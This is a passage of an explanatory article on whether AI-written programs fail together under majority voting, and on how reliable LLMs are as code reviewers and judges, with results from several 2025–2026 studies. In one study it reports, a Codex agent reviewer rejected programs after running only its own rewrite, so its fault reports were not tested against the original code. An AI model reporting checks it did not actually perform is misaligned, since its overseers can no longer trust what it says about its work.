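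If every angle of the triangle is under 90°, the two circles are the same. If one angle is over 90°, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, if A = (0, 0), B = (8, 0) and C = (4, 2), then AB is 8 long, and AC and BC are each √20. The angle at C is over 90° because 8² is more than 20 + 20.

- **Smallest enclosing circle:** The centre is (4, 0) and the radius is 4. A and B are on the circle, and C is inside it, 2 from the centre. No smaller circle could hold two points that are 8 apart.
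- **Circumcircle:** The centre is (4, −3), which is 5 from each of the three points, so the radius is 5.

If the allowed radius is 4.5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle gives the wrong answer. The error grows as the triangle gets flatter. With C at (4, 1), the smallest circle still has a radius of 4, but the circumcircle's radius is 8.5.

Ron and colleagues print an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5's Pascal program. The program first checks that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter, which is the only check an obtuse triangle needs. It then also calculates the circumcircle and rejects the points if that circle is too large.

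The mistake affects only 419 inputs in a million, partly because the rest of the program often hides it. Condition 9 is true if at least one suitable set of three points doesn't fit, so the program can misjudge one set and still get the condition right if another set doesn't fit. A program with this fault has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but a single test designed around an obtuse triangle could expose it.

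### Mistakes and ambiguous specifications

Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. The circle error doesn't support this, because the specification states that the points "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, which has only one reasonable meaning. The programs that used the circumcircle got the geometry wrong.

Conditions 3 and 10 are a better example of ambiguity. They are true if the angle formed by three points is less than π − ε or more than π + ε, where ε is part of the input. The specification allows a program to measure the angle in either direction, so an angle of a can also count as 2π − a. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can here, because programs must compare numbers to six significant digits, and six digits are less precise for a larger number.

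Suppose π − ε is 0.500000 and the angle is 0.499997. The angle is smaller in the sixth digit, so the condition is true. A program that measures the angle the other way gets 5.783188, and the limit, π + ε, is 5.783185. Both round to 5.78319, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is false. Both programs arguably follow the specification, but the test counts as correct only the one that agrees with the reference program.

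Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs failed in this way. The published totals imply that the 10 shared failures outside the circle group came from two programs, one in Pascal and one in Python, and this ambiguity probably caused them. If so, the circle error caused the other 419 of the 429 shared failures.

Four of the 1986 programs had a similar problem. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can also give a different answer at limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' weak grasp of numerical analysis, and they denied that any shared fault came from an ambiguous or deficient specification. They had already revised the specification after an earlier experiment, and the students could email questions about it. In another shared fault, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line forgot that the angle can be 180° as well as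 0°. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Ambiguity has caused more trouble in other experiments. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project on nuclear reactor shutdown software in which specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Programmers find many of their own coding mistakes during testing, but a misreading of the specification can survive because the program does what its author intended. In a second reactor project, with teams in England, Norway and Finland, all seven remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of them appeared in only one program, so an ambiguous sentence doesn't always lead everyone to the same mistake.

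The remedy depends on the cause. More precise wording should prevent the disagreement over angles. It wouldn't necessarily help a model that confuses two circles, although an explicit warning about obtuse triangles might. Ron and colleagues suggest using shared failures to find and repair ambiguous specifications automatically, but such a tool would need to detect when the specification is fine and the programs are wrong.

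### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three failed. Single programs averaged 387.44 failures, and groups of three averaged 130.99. The share with no failures was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups.

A group has the 419 circle failures if at least two of its members make the circle error. Eighteen of the 48 programs make this error, so 5,406 of the 17,296 groups (31%) have these failures. They account for almost all of the average number of failures per group, since 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 is about 131. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times.

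Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program, including about 10,000 from the worst program. Without that program, voting would have reduced average failures only from about 173 to 123. Excluding it also lowers redundancy effectiveness, by the measure used in the twelve-model experiment, from 0.66 to about 0.29. Protection against one bad program is still useful because nobody knows in advance which program will be bad.

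Voting helped the students' programs much more than the agents'. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculates that voting in groups of three reduced average failures in the 1986 data from 698 per million to 37, a factor of 19. Without the worst program, the factor was still 11. Individually, the agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but in groups of three they failed more than three times as often. The two experiments generated their random inputs differently, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the comparison shows how programs that are individually more reliable can fail more often as a group if they share the same mistake.

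Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs are a better investment than one excellent program, and increasingly so as quality improves. Ron and colleagues cite him in support of voting, but Littlewood and colleagues found in their reply to Hatton that the benefit can also shrink as programs improve. In data from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, voting cut failures by factors of 2 to 64 depending on the test conditions, and the smallest gains mostly came where single programs were already reliable. In 2026, a team that happened to choose one Codex program would have had no failures in the million tests, while a team that chose three programs at random had a 31% chance of keeping the circle error.

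### One specification and one run per combination

The launch problem may exaggerate how often programs fail together. Bishop points out that its specification combines many conditions with "or", which can hide a wrong value. Suppose an output is true if any of several conditions is true, and all but one of them are false on 10% of inputs. An error in the remaining condition changes the output only on those inputs. If two programs each miscalculate that condition 1% of the time, independently, each visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. If these visible failures were independent, the programs would fail together on 0.0001% of inputs, but the actual rate is 10% × 1% × 1%, or 0.001%, which is ten times as high. Bishop estimates that this effect could multiply shared failures in the launch problem by 10 or 100. Hidden errors can't explain why 16 programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, but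 the programs' use of the same wrong formula can.

The problem also contains a few traps that catch many programmers. Shape of Code reports that in an earlier study of programs written to solve it, one coding mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs and a second caused 16%. A specification without such traps might lead to fewer shared failures. However, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the 1986 programs sometimes caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

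Ron and colleagues ran each combination of harness, model and language only once. On a second attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 might use the right circle, or GPT-5.4 might use the wrong one. Repeated runs would show how consistently each model makes the circle error, and whether three programs from one model share it more often than programs from three different models.

The screening removed 30% of the combinations, and the agents had no chance to repair rejected programs. As in the twelve-model experiment, the average therefore overstates the reliability of a newly written program. Stricter screening would probably have removed the worst program but left most of the circle errors, because random tests rarely reveal them.

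Models from different companies may have made the same mistake because they learned from the same flawed solutions to the specification, which has been public since 1986, or from other code that confuses the two circles. They could also have made the error independently, since the circumcircle is the more familiar construction. Testing the models on a new geometry problem with a similar trap would help distinguish these explanations.

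### The dispute over safety-critical software

Knight and Leveson concluded in 1986 that engineers should wait for more evidence before relying on N-version programming where failure could endanger lives. Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, objected that their results came from a casual development process and student programmers. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed far less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They added that the NASA experiment, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures weren't independent.

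Their larger objection concerned the reliability such systems need. American aviation rules require failures of critical systems to be so rare that engineers usually aim for no more than one per billion hours of operation, or one per billion events such as landings. If a group of three programs passes a million random tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times per million tests. Showing a rate below one per billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. Engineers could avoid running so many tests by multiplying the failure rates of the separate programs, but only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

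Engineers have nevertheless used different programs side by side in Airbus flight controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection. Bishop considers this reasonable where the requirements are well established and the engineers also control quality carefully. Some of these systems run two programs and, instead of taking a majority vote, switch to a safe state, such as a red signal, if the outputs differ. This works only if the system has a safe state. Among the 48 agent programs, about 14% of pairs would have agreed on a wrong answer at least once in the million tests, while 32% of groups of three would have produced a wrong majority at least once.

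The debate resumed in June 2026 on a mailing list for safety engineers, after the publication of *Jas* (2026), in which one developer used AI to build five versions of an application in five languages. AI has removed the main economic objection to N-version programming, but Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, wanted more research before anyone called the method adequate for safety applications. He wrote that people with similar training make similar mistakes, and that the same may be true of language models. Tockey (2026), writing under the same title, argued that models trained on human code should be expected to repeat its common defects. Ron and colleagues' paper, which appeared later that month, supports both concerns, because 18 of its programs, written by models from several companies, contain the same circle error.

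## Using a second model to choose or check code

A majority vote keeps a mistake that most of the programs share. A team can also collect several models' answers and try to pick out a correct one, or ask one model to review code that another wrote.

### Picking from ten models' answers

In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested ten open-weight models, all now superseded. They took a smaller model (about 7 billion parameters) and a larger one (12 to 16 billion) from each of five families: CodeLlama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The tasks were 164 bugs in short Java functions (HumanEval-Java), 525 bugs from large open-source Java projects (Defects4J) and 454 LiveCodeBench problems.

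Each model gave ten answers per task, which made a pool of 100. A selection rule then kept ten, because developers are unlikely to look at more. A task counted as solved if any of those ten passed the tests.

On Defects4J, the best single model fixed 112 bugs with its ten answers. Together, the ten models fixed 205, so a perfect selector would have fixed 83% more than the best model. The gap was 16% on HumanEval-Java and 19% on LiveCodeBench. As in the vericoding benchmark, part of the gap comes from extra attempts, since the perfect selector had 100 answers to choose from and the best model had ten.

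The realistic selection rules used five measures. Two of them, CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore, compare each answer's code with that of every other answer in the pool. The other three measure the models' confidence in an answer from the probabilities they assign to its tokens. For each measure, one rule kept the answers closest to a consensus (the most similar or most confident), one kept those furthest from it, and one built a varied set by repeatedly adding the answer least like those already chosen.

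| How the ten answers were chosen | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| First answer from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Most similar, CodeBLEU | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Most similar, CodeBERTScore | 69 | 22 | 104 |
| Least similar, CodeBLEU | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| Least similar, CodeBERTScore | 111 | 125 | 110 |
| Most confident, likelihood per byte | 114 | 116 | 116 |
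| Most confident, entropy per byte | 113 | 122 | 112 |
| Most confident, total entropy | 91 | 53 | 125 |
| Least confident, likelihood per byte | 79 | 87 | 89 |
| Least confident, entropy per byte | 78 | 86 | 89 |
| Least confident, total entropy | 110 | 133 | 96 |
| Varied, CodeBLEU | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| Varied, CodeBERTScore | 130 | 157 | 162 |
| Varied, likelihood per byte | 133 | 152 | 158 |
| Varied, entropy per byte | 132 | 161 | 159 |
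| Varied, total entropy | 130 | 167 | 170 |
| Perfect selector | 141 | 205 | 185 |

Keeping the most similar answers fixed at most 25 Defects4J bugs, fewer than the 42 that the weakest of the ten models fixed alone. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers contain the same wrong fix in nearly the same words, 30 are wrong in various other ways and 10 are right. The ten most similar answers will probably all be copies of that wrong fix. Keeping ten copies is little better than keeping one, because if one fails, the others usually will too.

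The varied sets did best because they contained ten substantially different attempts. But these sets only narrow the choice to ten, and someone still needs good tests to find the one that works. The results provide little evidence about choosing a single answer to use without testing it.

Combining models can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers took five answers from each model in a pair, 17 of the 45 possible pairs fixed fewer Defects4J bugs than the better model did alone, by up to 15 bugs. When they used CodeBLEU to choose ten varied answers instead, every pair beat its better model. Combining newer models may help less. In the Lean tests, once the models had a fuller harness, the share of problems solved by at least one model was only 2 points above GPT-5.4's share alone.

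### Reviewers that reject correct code

A team without tests might ask a second model whether the code is right. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models correct programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of 40 short algorithms) and asked whether each program met its description. With one prompt, the model only had to answer yes or no. With the fullest prompt, it also had to explain any "no" and fix the code. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model accepted, first with the yes-or-no prompt and then with the fullest one.

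| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4 → 11.0 | 63.7 → 30.9 | 62.5 → 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 → 67.0 | 56.9 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 → 53.0 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 72.5 → 72.5 |

The paper reports a loss of about 20 to 40 points, but only GPT-4o lost that much. Claude lost 2 to 11 points and Gemini lost 0 to 6.

Every program in this test was correct, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. A follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), added buggy programs. On MBPP, the full prompt raised the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected from 35.9% to 87.9%, while the share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to almost zero. The longer prompt made GPT-4o stricter about all code, but GPT-4o was already rejecting nearly all the buggy programs. Across all five models, the most common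 reason for rejecting correct code was a supposed logic error (48%), followed by a requirement that wasn't in the description (14%).

Current models do much better. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six of them, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and added Java programs. The full prompt raised the average share of correct programs rejected from 10.6% to 16.0%. The increase ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes. With the full prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

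Some of the rejections were right. The original study's MBPP tests defined their checks but never ran them, and Farrag found defects in 79 of the 424 programs that an initial audit had labelled correct. With corrected labels, the six models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs with the short prompt and 5.9% with the full one. These figures may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that the models had rejected. The models accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt.

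### When the explanation comes first

Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. A model writes one token at a time, so it has already given its verdict when it starts to explain it. Mahmud (2026) shows in *RTLReviewBench* how much this order can matter. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy Verilog modules without running them. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

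Three of the weaker reviewer models were then tested with other prompts. Moving the explanation ahead of the verdict raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step but still give the verdict first lowered it by about 1 point. Telling them to trace the logic and explain before giving the verdict raised it by 11 to 16 points, with GPT-4.1 going from 70% to 86%. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

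This may explain why two other prompts in Jin and Chen's first study worked better. Both asked the model to analyse the requirements and the code before deciding, and one raised GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs from 52.4% to 85.4%. That study included no buggy programs, so it could not show whether the new prompts also made GPT-4o accept more of them.

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when most code is correct. If a share b of programs is buggy, and a reviewer rejects a share R of correct programs and accepts a share A of buggy ones, the share of its rejections that are false alarms is

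(1 − b)R / [(1 − b)R + b(1 − A)]

With the full prompt and corrected labels, the reviewer rejects 5.9% of correct programs (R) and accepts 0.8% of buggy ones (A). About 35% of its rejections are false alarms if 10% of programs are buggy, and about 85% are if only 1% are buggy. The same reviewer therefore becomes less useful as the model writing the code improves.

### A judge with the same blind spots

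A reviewer can also miss a mistake because it would make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models share mistakes on HELM, a leaderboard with results for 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected from random guesses among the three wrong options.

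*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose this judge model is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and a weaker model on 600. They are both right on 550 and both wrong on 150. The judge marks the weaker model correct whenever their answers match. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 150, the weaker model's grade is 550 + 50 = 600, its true score. If they do so on 60%, the grade is 550 + 90 = 640, 4 percentage points too high.

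The judge underrates a model better than itself. Suppose a stronger model is right on 900 questions, and that it and the judge are both right on 760 and both wrong on 60. Even if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the stronger model's grade is only 760 + 36 = 796, because the judge marks it wrong on the 140 questions that only it got right. The real data show the same pattern, and judges tended to overrate weaker models from their own company the most.

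These figures don't carry over directly to code, because a program can be wrong in far more than three ways and a model reviewing code doesn't usually write its own answer and look for an exact match. But a model that wrongly treats the circumcircle as the smallest circle around any three points would be unlikely to flag a program that makes the same mistake.

### Whether a different model finds more

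A reviewer from another company should help if shared blind spots are the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64, a statistically significant difference.

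However, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors in the 29 items with complete data, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82, and the difference could be chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, did no better at reviewing Claude's work than Claude itself did. The exact counts are uncertain because a script matched the reviews to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand.

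Testing reviewers on planted bugs can also overstate how well they find real ones. On 42 designs in Mahmud's benchmark, the twelve models missed a combined total of 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones.

A small experiment by the blogger clementzach used GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on a version of MBPP with stricter tests. The odds of catching a real bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. But the choice of reviewer made no measurable difference to how many programs were wrong in the end, because reviews seldom changed a program from wrong to right or the reverse.

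### Whether models favour their own code

A model that rates its own code too highly would be a poor choice for comparing its answers with another model's. To measure this bias, researchers have to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests confused the two, since a model that writes better answers should rate them higher.

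Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, avoided this problem by having both authors judge. They showed two models' MBPP solutions without names and asked which was better. GPT-5 chose its own code over DeepSeek-V3's 71% of the time, which looks like bias until you see that DeepSeek-V3 chose GPT-5's code 72% of the time. For models X and Y, the measure is

self-preference = share of X's solutions chosen when X judges − share of X's solutions chosen when Y judges

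Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own code over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's code 64.2% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first cancels out any opinion about quality that the two models share, and leaves a difference of 11 points. This was the only one of the four pairs that showed a clear effect. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the difference was −0.9 points.

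Much of that difference came from Claude's preference for documented code. Its solutions usually included a written description of the function, and it also tended to pick the documented solution when it judged two other models' code. After the researchers removed comments, descriptions and type labels and renamed the variables, the difference fell to 4.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The functions were short, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the judges, so the result may not hold for larger programs or stronger models.

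Models aren't good at recognising their own code. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed models one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it, the models were right 49% to 58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on code and other text and found that they often claimed whichever text they considered better. But when the researchers trained three models to recognise their own writing, the models also preferred it more than before, so self-preference could grow if future training teaches this skill.

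The order in which the two solutions are shown can also affect which one the model chooses. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports a gap of 8 to 24 points between general-purpose models' overall accuracy and a score that takes order into account. One remedy is to ask the model twice, with the order swapped the second time, and accept its choice only if it stays the same.

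### One model for the specification, code and tests

If one model writes the specification, code and tests, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. Farrag found a similar problem in MBPP. One task is to find the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Its worked example gives 4 as the answer for the input 5, but 4! is 24, which isn't a multiple of 5. The correct answer is 5. The reference program makes the same kind of mistake and still passed the audit's tests.

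Suppose a model receives this request without the faulty example and writes a formal specification, a program and tests. For an input n of at least 1, a good specification would say that the result m must satisfy three conditions:

- m is at least 1
- m! is divisible by n
- k! is not divisible by n for any k from 1 to m − 1

The table lists four ways this could go wrong and what each check could catch. The separate tests come from someone who has seen the request but not the model's specification or code.

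| Mistake | Verifier | Second model | Separate tests | Person reading the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is right, but the program stops one number too early and returns 4 for 5 | Catches it | Probably catches it | Catch it with an input such as 5 | Misses it, because the specification is right |
| The specification leaves out the third condition, and the program just returns n | Misses it | May catch it by comparing the code with the request | Catch it with an input of 6, where the answer is 3 | Catches it by noticing that nothing requires the smallest number |
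| The user counts 0 as a natural number, but the model doesn't | Misses it | May point out the ambiguity or make the same assumption | Catch it only if the tester uses an input of 1 and knows the user's meaning | Catches it if the reader knows what the user wants |
| The program is far too slow when n is a large prime number | Misses it, because the specification has no time limit | May point it out | Catch it with a large input and a time limit | May notice that there is no time limit |

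In the second row, the verifier accepts the program because n! is always divisible by n. The program could easily pass the model's own tests too. If the model has overlooked the word "smallest", it might write a test that expects 6 for an input of 6. It might also copy the program's output into the test as the expected answer, and then the test can't reveal any mistake already in the program.

The verifier is the only check here that covers every allowed input, but it doesn't check whether the specification matches what the user wanted. A person can compare the specification with the request, and these three lines take much less time to read than a program and its proof. People do miss errors in specifications, as the 80 doubtful ones in CLEVER show, so a few separate tests with hand-computed answers are still useful.

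A second model can check the requirements before anyone writes code. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) describes an industrial workflow that first turns written requirements into rules a reviewer can check, and marks any that are ambiguous or contradictory. A later step compares the code with the rules. In the factorial task, the first step could flag that "natural number" may or may not include 0.

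A reviewer that can run code also needs to run the program it is reviewing. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and had permission to run Python. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it ran only its own rewritten version, so those runs didn't test whether the original program had the fault it reported.

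### The cost of a review and the case for one strong model

The simplest alternative to adding a second model is to have the best available model write the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, each wrote a draft. A reviewer then read each draft without running the code and returned a final program.

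| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final pass rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 s |
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 s |
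| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 s |

No combination beat Claude working alone. If a writer's pass rate is p, and the reviewer fixes a share f of wrong drafts and breaks a share r of correct ones, the review changes the pass rate by

(1 − p)f − pr

Since 91.4% of Claude's drafts were already correct (p = 0.914), a reviewer had few errors to fix and many correct drafts it could break. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed 30% of the wrong drafts when reviewing. At that rate, a reviewer lowers overall accuracy if it breaks more than 2.8% of the correct drafts. Claude broke 2.8%, which left accuracy unchanged, while GPT-5.5 broke 12.3%, which lowered it.

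For a team that starts with GPT-5.5, adding a Claude review costs about $1.40 for each additional problem solved. Switching to Claude as the writer costs about 18 cents for each additional problem, because Claude alone is only slightly more expensive than GPT-5.5 alone. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.5, since one of its failures came from stray formatting around a working program, and Xiang and colleagues don't say how many others had the same cause.

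The reviewer in this experiment had to return a complete program even when the draft was fine, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. It is safer to keep the draft unless there is evidence against it. In their second study, Jin and Chen proposed running both the rejected program and the reviewer's fix, then overruling the rejection if the two behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. When Farrag applied this method to the six current models' reviews of Python programs, it overruled 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct. The share of buggy programs accepted rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

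An explanation and a fix can also be worth a few extra false alarms. Farrag estimates that, for 100 programs of which 10 are buggy, the full prompt causes about two more false alarms than the short one but provides nine fixes that pass the tests. Whether that saves time depends on how long a developer takes to check a false alarm, which Farrag didn't measure.

When one model is already a strong reviewer, more reviews add little. In Mahmud's benchmark, a majority vote of three models from different companies scored 97.4%, the same as the best single model. Asking one model five times didn't help either, because it gave the same verdict every time on 93% to 94% of the modules. Money for a second review may be better spent on separate tests or on having someone read the specification, since either can catch a mistake that the model makes every time.
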